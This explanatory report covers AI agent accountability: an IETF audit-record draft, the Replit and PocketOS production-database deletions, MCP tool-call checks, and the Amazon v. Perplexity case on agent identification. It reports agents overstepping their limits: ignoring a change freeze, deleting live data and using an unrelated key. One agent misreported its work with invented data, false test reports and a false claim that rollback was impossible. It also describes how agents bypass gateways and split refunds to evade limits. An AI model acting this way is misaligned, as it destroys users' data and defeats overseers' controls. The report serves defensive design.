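Kühlewind and Birkholz wrote their September 2026 proposal for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It is an individual draft with no formal standing as a standard. They illustrate the need for it with a user who asks an agent to book a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. The user can't tell which of the three agents went wrong, because no single company knows everything that happened.

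Under the proposal, each participant records its own part. There are four kinds of record, and the email run would produce all of them:

- An interaction record holds the employee's original instruction and the manager's response to the request for approval.
- A delegation record shows what authority the main agent gave to any other agent that helped with the draft, and with what limits.
- An authorisation transition record shows the moment at which the manager's approval gave the agent permission to send.
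- An action record describes the sending itself, at the point where it took effect.

All these records carry the same trace identifier, a code that travels with the request from one system to the next. Each record also refers to the event that led to it, so an auditor can reconstruct the sequence. Unlike the Consolidated Audit Trail, the IETF design doesn't need a central database to link the records, but every company along the way must pass the identifier on correctly.

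The draft's sample records illustrate what an auditor could do with such links. In one record, an agent creates a calendar event at 10:00. In another with the same trace identifier, the user gives permission to write to the calendar at 10:02. If both records described a single run, the agent would have acted two minutes before it had permission. The samples are only placeholders, and the discrepancy is probably unintended, but an auditor could find it only by reading the two records together.

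The draft also offers two optional protections. Attestation adds technical evidence to a record about the software and settings that were running when the system created it. A transparency log is a separate service that adds the record, or just its fingerprint, to an append-only list and returns a receipt. This would supply the outside copy that a company's own hash chain lacks. If the company later rewrote the entry about the blocked email draft, the entry's new fingerprint would not match the one on the list.

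Kühlewind and Birkholz say their design does not help if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the parties collude. It is meant for investigation after the event, and using the same records to stop an agent is outside its scope. Like the hash chain, the design depends on at least some of those involved recording honestly. Its advantage is that a single dishonest company would usually have to contradict someone else's records.

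The proposal has moved slowly through the IETF. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, requested a session in May aimed at forming a working group, the kind of committee that develops a standard. The IETF declined on 6 July, but AUDIT got a session at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, mentions it among several discussions there about identifying agents, and worries that shared identifiers could let services link a person's activities.

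The November session was a "birds of a feather" meeting, which the IETF's *Birds of a Feather (BOF)* describes as an initial discussion of a topic. The IETF's agenda ruled out presentations of draft solutions and set aside half an hour to discuss scope and charter and ten minutes for questions to the room. It is not yet clear whether the session will lead to a working group. Even a favourable show of hands would probably not have settled the matter. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), from a similar session in July, record such votes as non-binding, with consensus still to be confirmed on the mailing list.

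## The Replit database deletion and the checking of tool calls

Records like these help an investigator afterwards, but stopping the email would have required a check that ran before the tool call took effect. In July 2025 a coding agent deleted a company's live database, although its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. The agent was able to do this because nothing checked its commands before they ran.

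### The deletion at SaaStr

Replit sells a service for "vibe coding", in which a user describes a program in ordinary language and an agent writes it. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, had spent about nine days building an application with it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) follows the experiment through Lemkin's posts. On 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. The next day he complained that the agent was covering up faults with invented data and false test reports. The agent then deleted his production database, which by SaaStr's own count held records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

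Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, and nobody disputes that he had told the agent not to proceed without human approval. SaaStr reports eleven warnings in capital letters about the freeze. The Register reports Lemkin's remark about eleven warnings alongside a different fault, a database of 4,000 invented people, so the count may not refer to the freeze.

The agent could still change anything in the live database. At the time, Replit apps used one database for both testing and live data, which Lemkin's team had not realised, so a command meant for test data would run on the real records. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and no component between the agent and the database enforced it.

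When Lemkin questioned the agent, it produced a message admitting that it had run unauthorised commands after "panicking" at empty query results, and calling the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" (Fortune, 2025). Like any agent's account of its own actions, this is weak evidence. A more practical problem was that the agent told Lemkin a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. The rollback worked when he used it. The Stack points out that Replit's guide already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. SaaStr calls the agent's false claim a lie, but also notes that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation, so the model may have made up an answer.

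Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data and called this "unacceptable". Within days he announced separate databases for testing and live use, better rollback, and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. Replit also gave the agent access to the internal documentation.

According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can now change the development database freely but can access the live one only through a read-only copy. If the agent removes a column from a table in development, the live database keeps that column until the user publishes the new version. Before publishing, Replit flags changes that could delete data, lets the user try them on a temporary copy and waits for approval.

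A freeze on live data therefore no longer depends on the model following an instruction. But the protection covers only the databases that Replit manages, so if a user stores the password to an outside database in the project, the agent can presumably do whatever that password permits. Replit's documentation also warns that some older apps may still use one database for both development and live data. Separating the databases also doesn't enforce a freeze on code. Lemkin tried another code freeze on 20 July, and the agent broke it within seconds. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode solves this.

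### The PocketOS deletion

Separating test and live systems helps little if the agent can find a key to the live one, as happened nine months later at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's test environment. Jer Crane, the company's founder, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a problem with a login credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data.

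To do this the agent needed a key, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the key to manage web addresses, without realising that it could also delete data. The agent sent one command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give the company instructions, and deleted the volume containing the live database. This took nine seconds. On Saturday morning customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and helped the firms rebuild later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

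Crane stresses that the agent was working under written safety rules and, when asked, quoted them and listed the ones it had broken. One of those rules banned destructive commands in git, a program for managing versions of code, unless the user requested them. Read literally, the rule did not cover storage volumes, and the agent applied it to them only in its message after the deletion.

Railway later recovered the data. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's web dashboard already had 48 hours to undo it, but the API deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to the API.

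Crane complains that every Railway key is in effect a master key. Abdelwahab replies that narrower keys existed, but concedes that the process for creating a key did not make the choice obvious. Both have a point, because Railway did offer narrower keys, but they mostly limit where a key works, and Crane wanted to limit what it can do. A key confined to the test environment would probably have protected the live database, while a key that could only change web addresses could not have deleted a volume in any environment.

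### Written rules and enforced limits

Crane writes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing." A system prompt holds the standing rules that the harness gives the model, such as the shop's £100 rule on refunds. No separate step checks the model's next action against these rules. A clear rule makes a forbidden action less likely, but how much less depends on the model and the rest of the text it receives.

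When a deletion command reaches a read-only database, the database checks the permissions of the sender's account and returns an error. It does this whether the model misread the instruction, forgot it or followed a malicious message.

Written rules are still worth having. They can cover situations that permission settings can't, as with "ask before doing anything a customer would find strange", and a model that usually follows them will make fewer bad attempts. But a deployer who needs to know that something cannot happen has to check that a component of the system would prevent it.

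Computer security specialists have called such a component a reference monitor since the 1970s. It must check every attempted action, be protected from tampering by anyone it restrains, and be small enough to verify. Tallam connects checking agents to a related set of principles by the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder. One of these principles is a safe default, which means that an action does not go ahead if the checker fails or gives no answer.

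Railway's 48-hour delay failed the requirement to run on every attempt because it applied to the dashboard but not the API. Tampering is a particular worry with coding agents because their job is to edit files. If an agent can edit the file that holds the checker's settings, it might switch the check off while trying to clear an error. Letting the agent read the service's key is just as bad, because the agent can then contact the service directly, bypassing the check.

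The need for a check small enough to verify is a reason to use plain rules. An engineer can test fairly thoroughly whether an account can write to a database, but can't test as thoroughly a second language model that reads each call and judges whether it looks dangerous. Such a model may still catch problems that no fixed rule anticipates.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that an agent's authorization should be checked at each tool call. A system that approves an agent once, at startup, and gives it a broad key has no later point at which to check whether a particular deletion falls within the task. At PocketOS the key was valid, and nothing in the system checked whether a job in the test environment called for deleting live data.

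### How a tool call travels through MCP

Many agents now make their tool calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format for connecting AI applications to tools and data. *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* (Duraphe) explains that each AI company previously built its own incompatible connections. Developers download the official software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the project's 28 July announcement of its latest version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 tools in public MCP projects by February 2026, with a growing share taking actions.

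The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three roles. The host is the application that runs the model, and it does much of the work this report has attributed to the harness. A server is a program that offers tools. The host creates a client for each server it uses, and the client handles all communication with that server. In the refund example, the shop's support application would be the host, with one client connected to an order server and another to a payment server.

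A refund would then go through these steps, each of which offers a place for a check or a record:

1. The client asks the payment server for a list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description and the inputs it accepts, such as an order number and an amount. It can leave out tools that this caller has no permission to use. The host should record the list, because it can change between one day and the next.
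2. The host gives the list to the model, which picks the refund tool and fills in the inputs. The host can refuse the call here, or show it to the clerk and wait for approval. It also has the full conversation, so it can record why the refund came up as well as how much it was for.
3. The client sends the call to the server. If the connection runs over a network, the shop can route it through a gateway, a checkpoint that can record, refuse or limit calls from all its agents.
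4. The payment server checks the inputs and the caller's permission. It can also pause and ask for something more, such as confirmation from the user, in which case the client sends the call again with the answer attached. The server has to rely on the client to have put the question to a person.
5. The server makes the refund and returns the result, which the client passes to the model. If the host and the server each keep a record, a later comparison can expose an altered entry, much as two brokers' reports of the same order do.

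The server has access only to what the host sends it, because the protocol's designers wanted the full conversation to stay with the host. This protects the customer's privacy, but it also means the payment server cannot check whether anyone complained about a broken kettle.

An MCP server can be a local program that the client starts on the same machine or a remote service that the client reaches over the web. MCP's authorisation rules apply only to remote connections. With Railway's remote server, for example, the user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may manage, and the client receives a short-lived key. The client sends such a key with each request, so the server can check it every time.

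Local servers instead take their credentials from the environment they run in, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026). These can include a long-lived key stored on the machine, like the one PocketOS's agent found. For companies with many agents, Duraphe welcomes a newer option that lets the IT department grant and withdraw agents' access through the system it already uses for staff accounts.

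### Logging and tracing in the July 2026 version

The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to validate the inputs to every tool, control access and limit the rate of calls. It only recommends, using the word "should", that a human always be able to refuse a tool call and that clients ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and log tool use for audit. A developer can therefore build a host that keeps no log and still follow the specification.

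The advice on logging does not specify which fields to record, a retention period or any protection against alteration. A log of only tool names and times would arguably satisfy it, but would not be enough to settle the case of the misdirected email.

The specification reserves a place in each message for a trace identifier like the one Kühlewind and Birkholz propose, but using it is optional. Duraphe criticises MCP for lacking built-in standards for tracing and logging. That is fair in that MCP requires neither, but companies that want to link their records now have an agreed place to put the identifier.

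A log of Model Context Protocol (MCP) traffic will not reliably identify the agent either. Clients should give a name and version with each request, but they choose the name themselves and the protocol does not verify it. The MCP documentation therefore warns against relying on these names for security decisions.

The July version also began to retire MCP's own logging feature. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) recommends that developers write logs to the program's ordinary error output or use OpenTelemetry, an open-source monitoring system. The feature will remain for at least a year, and Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, a guide for Python programmers, notes that nothing within the protocol replaces it. The effect on oversight is limited because the feature let a server send log messages to a client that had asked for them, which helps find faults but falls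 well short of an audit record.

### Routes around a gateway

The same version made gateways easier to build. Each remote request must now name the tool in its header, the part of a web message that intermediaries can read without opening the contents. A gateway can therefore easily block every call to the refund tool.

Blocking only large refunds takes more work because the amount is not normally in the header. A server can ask clients to copy chosen inputs there, but only if they are text, whole numbers or true-or-false values. An amount stored as a decimal number, such as $25.00, can't be copied. Unless the developer stores it in whole cents, as 2,500, the gateway must read the contents of each request.

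None of this helps if the agent bypasses the gateway. PocketOS's agent had a command line and used the program curl to send a web request straight to Railway's API. Railway already had an MCP server with a fixed set of tools, but a gateway in front of that server would not have recorded the request. Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed set makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" can hold only for an agent that has no other route to Railway.

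An agent that controls the user's logged-in browser, as in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, also bypasses the gateway. It can click "delete" on a website, and the site receives the request under the user's login. Messages to and from local MCP servers don't reach a network gateway either, because they pass between two programs on one machine.

A deployer can close some of these routes by running the agent on a machine that can connect only to the gateway and storing the keys only in the gateway. A direct request to Railway would then fail for lack of a key, even if the agent found a way to send it. Browsers are harder to restrict, because a browser that can reach only approved services is not much use for general work.

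The service is often the best place for a limit, because every request reaches it, however it is sent. Railway's 48-hour delay now applies whether the deletion comes from the dashboard or from a program. Crane similarly wants limits enforced in the services that agents connect to. But customers cannot add this protection themselves. PocketOS had to wait for Railway to change its API, and Railway did so only after the deletion.

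### Three refunds of $20

Even a check that no agent can avoid may fail if it is applied to each call separately. Suppose a shop lets its agent refund up to $25 without approval, and the payment server enforces the limit. A customer wants $60 back on one order. The server refuses the agent's request for $60. The agent then requests $20 three times, and the server allows each refund because it is under the limit.

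An agent may split a refund to get around a limit without trying to cheat. MCP recommends passing the error from a rejected request back to the model so that it can correct the request and try again, and a model that reads "maximum refund $25" could easily take that as a hint to split the amount.

| Request | Checker that looks at each call alone | Checker that keeps a total for the order |
|---|---|---|
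| $60 | Refuses | Refuses |
| $20 | Allows | Allows, total now $20 |
| $20 | Allows | Refuses, total would be $40 |
| $20 | Allows | Refuses, total would be $40 |
| Paid to customer | $60 | $20 |

Tallam proposes that the checker should be able to change a request, pass it to a person or postpone it, as well as refuse it. Here it could cut the second $20 refund to $5, the amount left under the limit, or send the whole $60 claim to a manager.

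The shop must decide what to attach the total to. MCP no longer has sessions, so a server may not assume that two requests belong together because they arrived over the same connection. If the server needs to link them, the client has to send an identifier with each request. If the agent could request a new identifier, the total would start again from zero each time it did. The order number is a better choice, because the agent cannot create a new order just by asking for another refund.

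A limit on each order still allows three $20 refunds on three different orders. A limit on each customer would prevent this, but would also block refunds for someone who really received three broken mugs. If the agent can issue vouchers through another tool, the checker has to count the vouchers too.

If two refund requests arrive together, the checker may read a refund total of zero for each and pass both, unless it reserves the money for the first before forwarding it. If the connection breaks before the server's reply arrives, the client must resend the request under a new number, even though the payment server may already have paid the first one. To avoid paying twice, the shop needs a refund reference that stays the same when the client retries.

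One shop with one payment server can handle all this with careful bookkeeping. This is much harder when several agents work through several companies and no company sees the total. Surapani and colleagues call limits across several calls "aggregation bounds" and list them among the main unresolved problems in controlling agents.

### Delay, approval and intent

Mediation delays tool calls, but automatic checks account for little of the delay. Aegis added about eight milliseconds to a typical call. Waiting for a person takes far longer, and people who must approve every call soon stop reading what they approve. MCP's advice to keep a human able to refuse calls does not address this.

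A better design requires fewer approvals. Replit collects the agent's changes to the database structure, marks the dangerous ones, and asks for approval once, at publication. Railway's delay makes deletions easy to undo, so a customer can review them afterwards instead of approving each one beforehand, as Shavit and colleagues suggested for reversible actions.

When an action needs approval, the request has to reach a person through a channel the agent cannot use. Crane suggests making the user type the volume's name, or confirm by text message or email. An agent could type the name as easily as it sent the original command. Text messages and email are safer, as long as the agent has no access to the user's phone or inbox.

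An undo period works only if someone notices the loss before the period ends. PocketOS discovered its loss within minutes, but a company might not miss an old archive for months. Replit keeps a removed database for seven days and has a separate process for recovering individual deleted rows. An undo period also can't retrieve an email that someone has already read.

Judging intent is the hardest problem. Railway received a valid key and a correctly written request to delete a volume. Customers sometimes want that, and nothing in the request showed that this one was a mistake. Tallam accepts this limitation and says the proposed design governs what agents do but not how models behave.

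An enforced limit can at least cap the loss without any judgement of intent. If the shop's agent refunds an order because of a false story about a broken kettle, the $25 limit caps the loss on that order. Across 10,000 orders the same weakness could cost $250,000, so the shop also needs a daily limit on total refunds. Enforced limits also block some legitimate work. Replit's agent cannot correct a misspelt customer name in the live database, so the user has to switch on editing and do it by hand.

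A second model could read the conversation and judge whether each refund made sense. If it ran in the host, it would have information that the payment server lacks. But a convincing lie might fool both models, and nobody can verify the second model the way they could verify a fixed rule. It is therefore safer to add the model to the limits than to replace them with it, so that the $25 and daily caps still apply when it is wrong.

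## Amazon v. Perplexity and whether an agent must identify itself

When an agent works through its user's logged-in browser, the website has trouble telling the agent from the user. Amazon and Perplexity, an AI start-up, have been in court since November 2025 over an agent that shops this way. Amazon wants to know when a customer is using the agent so that it can refuse to serve the agent.

### How Comet shops

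Perplexity released its browser, Comet, in 2025. Comet runs on the user's own machine, as Google Chrome does, and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, an opinion of the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, describes how the Assistant works. Suppose a user asks it to buy a kettle:

1. Comet requests a page from Amazon under the user's login and displays it.
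2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back an instruction, such as which kettle to click on.
4. The Assistant clicks, Comet sends Amazon the resulting request, and the cycle starts again.

Perplexity's servers help to choose each step, but they never connect to Amazon's servers.

With each request, browsers usually send a user-agent string, a short line of text that names the software. Perplexity chose not to send one that would show when the Assistant was active. With such a string, Amazon could have blocked the Assistant and still served people who used Comet as an ordinary browser.

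Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow the company's AI products in its store. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the Assistant's string after that first block, and the appeals court did not resolve the dispute.

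### The injunction and its reversal

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Both are criminal laws that also let victims sue. Amazon also asked for a preliminary injunction to keep the Assistant out of its store while the case continued.

District Judge Maxine Chesney granted the injunction on 9 March 2026, though she thought it a close call, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026). According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), a central question was whether the customer's consent was enough or Amazon's terms of service decided the matter, and Chesney sided with Amazon. Perplexity appealed the next day, and a series of stays kept the injunction on hold, so customers probably never lost the Assistant.

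On 4 August three appeal judges overturned the injunction. The CFAA covers anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. Chesney had focused on whether Amazon authorised the access. The appeal judges first asked who had accessed Amazon's computers, and decided it was the customer.

The Supreme Court has described access as entering a computer system or a part of it, such as a database. Perplexity received screenshots from the customer's computer and sent back instructions, and the judges held that this alone did not count as entering Amazon's servers. The Assistant could not be the one that entered either, because the law applies to people and organisations, and the judges classed the Assistant as a tool.

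Amazon had a reasonable counterargument. Perplexity's servers direct the Assistant, which does far more on its own than a browser that fills in a saved address. In 2016 the same court had held the company Power Ventures liable for triggering messages on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though Facebook's users had agreed to the messages. The judges answered that that decision had assumed access without discussing it. They added that the CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, so courts must resolve real ambiguity against liability. On Amazon's reading, a customer who used the Assistant might be guilty of aiding a crime.

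The result depended heavily on where the browser runs. If Perplexity had run it in a data centre and streamed the screen to customers, Perplexity's machines would have connected to Amazon, and Perplexity would have lost its main argument. It might still have won, because the judges also relied on the risk to customers and the statute's purpose. In a note for retailers, the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) also concludes that hacking claims are harder to sustain when an agent works through the customer's account and device.

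Running an agent on the customer's machine may not always protect its provider. The judges did not decide what would follow if Perplexity controlled the Assistant closely enough to enter Amazon's servers itself. The lawyer Kieran McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the ruling but notes that it is narrow. In comments on the same post, the law professor Eric Goldman suggests that a provider that does enough for its users will cross an "undefined and currently invisible line" and become legally responsible. Goldman draws a comparison with a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. As Goldman understands the facts, RMG also relayed the brokers' requests through many network addresses to make them harder to block.

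The judges set no general rules for AI agents. They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs) or whether the Assistant should have identified itself. Identification might have mattered to whether the access was authorised, but they did not reach that question. Their opinion leaves Amazon free to regulate access through the terms its customers accept.

### The amended complaint and the block on Muse

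Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did, and that the complaint relies more on contract law than on hacking law. The appeal judges confined their holding to the record before them, so another court might decide the question of access differently if Perplexity's servers did more than the judges understood.

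The evening before, Amazon had started blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, as Bishop (2026) first reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says the details go into secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them.

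Amazon evidently recognised Muse without Muse declaring itself. Websites can look for clues such as the speed and pattern of clicks, but this misses some agents and blocks some people. It also takes a lot of work, and Chesney found that Amazon's staff had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet.

### Five ways to identify an agent

A website would not have to guess if agents carried a reliable identifier. The main options differ in how much they prove.

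| Identifier | What it proves | Who can forge it | What a website gains | What an investigator gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared string | Only that the sender wrote the text | Anyone | A cheap way to sort honest agents from other traffic | A label in the site's log, if the agent was honest |
| Published network address | That the request came through a listed machine | Anyone who can send traffic through that machine | A check on whether the string is true | The name of a company to ask for records |
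| Signed request | That someone with the operator's secret key signed it | Anyone who steals the key | Reliable recognition of the operator | Evidence that the operator cannot easily disown |
| Instance identifier | Which running copy acted, if a trusted issuer signed it | Anyone, if nobody signed it | The ability to block one faulty run and leave the rest | A way to connect the steps of one run |
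| Delegated token | That an account holder granted a particular permission | Anyone who steals a token that is not tied to a key | Limits that it can enforce or withdraw | A record of who allowed what, and when |

The user-agent string is a weak form of identification because nothing verifies it. Browser makers have long imitated one another's strings to get past websites that favoured a particular browser, and Chrome's still begins with "Mozilla", a name from the Netscape browser of the 1990s. Someone scraping a website can just as easily use the name of a well-regarded agent.

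Network addresses are harder to fake because the website sends its reply to the address the request came from. Several companies publish lists of the addresses their automated visitors use. These lists can identify an agent that runs in its developer's data centre, but not Comet, whose requests come from customers' homes and offices. This design helped Perplexity in court, but it also makes Comet harder to recognise.

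Signed requests use the same kind of digital signature that can protect an audit record. The agent's software signs a few details of each request, such as the website's name and the time, and the website checks the signature with the operator's published public key. Because the signature covers the name and time, a dishonest website cannot reuse it to pose as the agent on another site or a week later. The IETF published a general standard for signing web messages in 2024, and engineers have been adapting it for bots and agents.

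Signing an agent's requests is difficult when the agent runs on the user's machine. If every copy of Comet contained the same secret key, a skilled user could extract it and sign anything in the Assistant's name. Perplexity could give each copy its own key, but websites could then compare keys to track a customer from site to site. Perplexity's servers could instead sign each request, which would be more reliable but would involve the company more closely in each visit to Amazon. The court left open how much involvement is too much.

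A signature identifies the operator but not which of its agents acted. Chan and colleagues define an instance as the model and its supporting software as they run for a particular user, with their own history, tools and memory. If one customer's Assistant ordered 400 kettles, Amazon could use an instance identifier to stop that run without blocking everyone else. When an agent creates a second agent for part of a task, someone must also decide whether the second gets its own identifier. Flanagan reports that engineers at the IETF's November meeting were still working out how to distinguish a program's identity from that of one running copy.

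A delegated token shows that an agent has a customer's permission to act. The customer logs in to Amazon and agrees that the Assistant may spend up to $50 today. Amazon then issues a token, a code representing this permission, and the Assistant sends it with each request. The short-lived keys that Railway gives to agents work similarly. The Assistant never needs the customer's password, and Amazon can reject a $60 order or cancel the token without locking the customer out. But only Amazon can issue tokens for its store, so it can refuse every agent by issuing none.

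None of these identifiers shows that an agent is safe. A correctly signed request may come from an agent following a malicious instruction hidden in a product review. Chan and colleagues propose adding certificates, which let an auditor or another party vouch for particular facts about an agent, such as which tools it can use or what data it collects. A website could then turn away agents without certain safeguards, much as browsers warn people about sites that don't encrypt their traffic. These certificates depend on the auditor's reliability, and they can become outdated if the agent changes after the audit.

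### Why websites want to know

Websites have a good security reason to want agents to identify themselves. Suppose a customer tells Amazon that they never ordered a kettle. Amazon can see that the order came from the customer's account and computer, but it may not be able to tell whether the customer or the Assistant placed it. Perplexity may still have the screenshots and instructions, but Amazon has no reason to request them unless it knows that an agent was involved. A truthful user-agent string would have marked the order as coming from an agent. If many customers made the same complaint, Amazon could also check whether one agent had placed all the orders.

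In a cease-and-desist letter, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of evading identification and so interfering with Amazon's efforts to manage security risks. Amazon also pointed out that Perplexity's terms give it broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security. Perplexity says login details stay on customers' own machines. That answers part of the complaint, but a malicious web page might still mislead an agent that never sends a password anywhere.

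Amazon also says the Assistant makes shopping worse, for example by not offering customers the option to add a product to a delivery already on its way. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which it says should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. The comparison fits a company that resells another's goods better than it fits software that a customer runs on their own computer.

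The appeal judges found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon's security expert could not fully reproduce the reported risks, according to Perplexity, and only one of the expert's examples involved a shopping website, which was not Amazon. The judges were deciding only whether Amazon needed urgent protection, so their finding does not show that shopping agents are safe. But a security risk is a better reason to require agents to identify themselves than to ban them completely. A store that knew an agent was shopping could ask the customer to confirm an unusual order and process other orders as normal.

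### Labels and rival agents

Perplexity and its supporters fear that websites will use any label to shut agents out, and Amazon has given them some reason to. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (November 2025) reported that Amazon had blocked "ChatGPT-User", the name under which ChatGPT fetches live web pages to answer a question. OpenAI's agent had identified itself, and Amazon used that label to block it. According to the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents too. If agents that identify themselves lose access while agents that hide their identity get in, developers have a reason to hide their agents' identity.

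Amazon also competes with these agents. Its chatbot, Rufus, recommends products, and its "Buy For Me" tool shops across other brands from inside Amazon's app. PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* describes outside agents as a threat to Amazon's advertising business and its direct relationship with shoppers. An agent that simply picks the cheapest suitable product will not be swayed by sponsored ones. Perplexity accused Amazon of being "more interested in serving you ads" in a statement reported by Insurance Journal (2025).

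The digital rights group EFF (2026) told the appeals court, in a brief with Mozilla and others, that letting website owners police the tools people use to reach the internet would undermine competition. The brief also persuaded the judges on the technical facts, and the opinion quotes its account of how Comet works. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation, filed a separate brief. The institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) explains its concern that Amazon's reading of the law would discourage public-interest journalism and research. A researcher checking whether a store shows different prices to different customers, for example, may need software that automates visits, which the store would have good reason to block. After the ruling, the institute called the decision "a win for user control".

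These arguments are strongest against making it a crime for an agent to use a website that has refused it access. They are weaker against requiring agents to identify themselves, because a government could also limit the reasons for which a dominant store may turn them away. Without such limits, though, disclosure mostly helps the store.

Customers still face some risk under contract law. Ballard Spahr advises retailers to ban automated agents explicitly in their terms. Amazon could then try to enforce such a ban against people who use Comet, although it has so far pursued Perplexity. Goldman worries that if many websites adopt these terms, people will take on legal risk without realising it, but also asks why the law should ignore a refusal as clear as Amazon's. Website operators need to keep hostile traffic out, but Goldman expects them to claim more power than that requires.

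### Accountability without a name

Identifying an agent can also expose the person behind it. Flanagan gives the example of a traveller who asks an agent to find a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer knowing. Ordinary browsing would show only that the traveller had visited airline websites, but the agent's requests could reveal the illness, the budget and the interview. Even a bare label identifying a visitor as an agent can single out someone who uses one because a disability makes websites hard to navigate.

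These privacy concerns carry less weight in Amazon's store, where customers log in and give a delivery address. Amazon already knew who the customer was but had no sign that an agent was acting. A string reading "AI agent active" would have provided one without disclosing anything more about the customer. The harder cases are websites that people can read without an account and services where an account shows only a made-up name.

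Even there, a website may need to know that separate accounts belong to separate people. Chan and colleagues cite a man who fraudulently obtained more than $10 million in Spotify royalties by automating the creation and streaming of music, using multiple fake accounts. But they warn that reducing anonymity can endanger people's safety and discourage whistleblowing, so they do not recommend tying every agent to a legal identity.

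For ordinary web use, one protection is to give an agent a different code on each website. A shop could then recognise a returning agent, but the shop and a clinic could not use the codes to match their records. They could still match them by other means, such as an email address. The Consolidated Audit Trail deliberately does the opposite and gives each investor a single code.

A blind signature lets a website check that an issuer, perhaps a bank, has vouched for someone without learning whom. The bank first checks that the user is a real person. The user's device then creates a random token and disguises it, and the bank signs the disguised version, much like signing a form through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The device removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on a token the bank has never seen. Even if the bank and the website share their records, they cannot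 use the token to identify the user. This strongly protects the user's privacy, but if the agent then commits fraud, an investigator cannot trace it through the token.

Group signatures, which cryptographers introduced in 1991, make it possible to trace an anonymous agent to its user. The bank enrols its verified customers as a group and gives each a different secret key. An agent signs with its user's key, and the website can tell only that some member of the group signed. A separate party, the opener, holds a key that reveals which member it was. If the agent defrauds the website, a court can order the opener to name the user. Everyone else stays anonymous as long as the opener is honest and nobody steals its key. Splitting that key between two organisations would make abuse harder, though a government could still compel both. The system also needs rules on what justifies identifying a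 signer. Chan and colleagues leave that question open for any intermediary that holds identities.

A website can settle many disputes without knowing anyone's name, as long as somebody will pay. Chan and colleagues mention that an insurer might take responsibility for some of an agent's actions. The agent could carry a signed promise from the insurer to cover losses up to, say, $500. If the agent ordered goods and the payment failed, the store would claim from the insurer, which knows who its customer is and could recover the money from them privately. Before paying, the insurer would probably want a record of what the agent had done.

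## A hacking campaign run through Claude and what hosting the weights allows

The company that hosts an agent's model receives every request the harness sends to it, whereas a website often has to guess whether a visitor is an agent. In September 2025 Anthropic, which develops and hosts Claude, discovered from such requests that hackers were using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic cut them off, but a few of the break-ins had already succeeded.

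### The campaign

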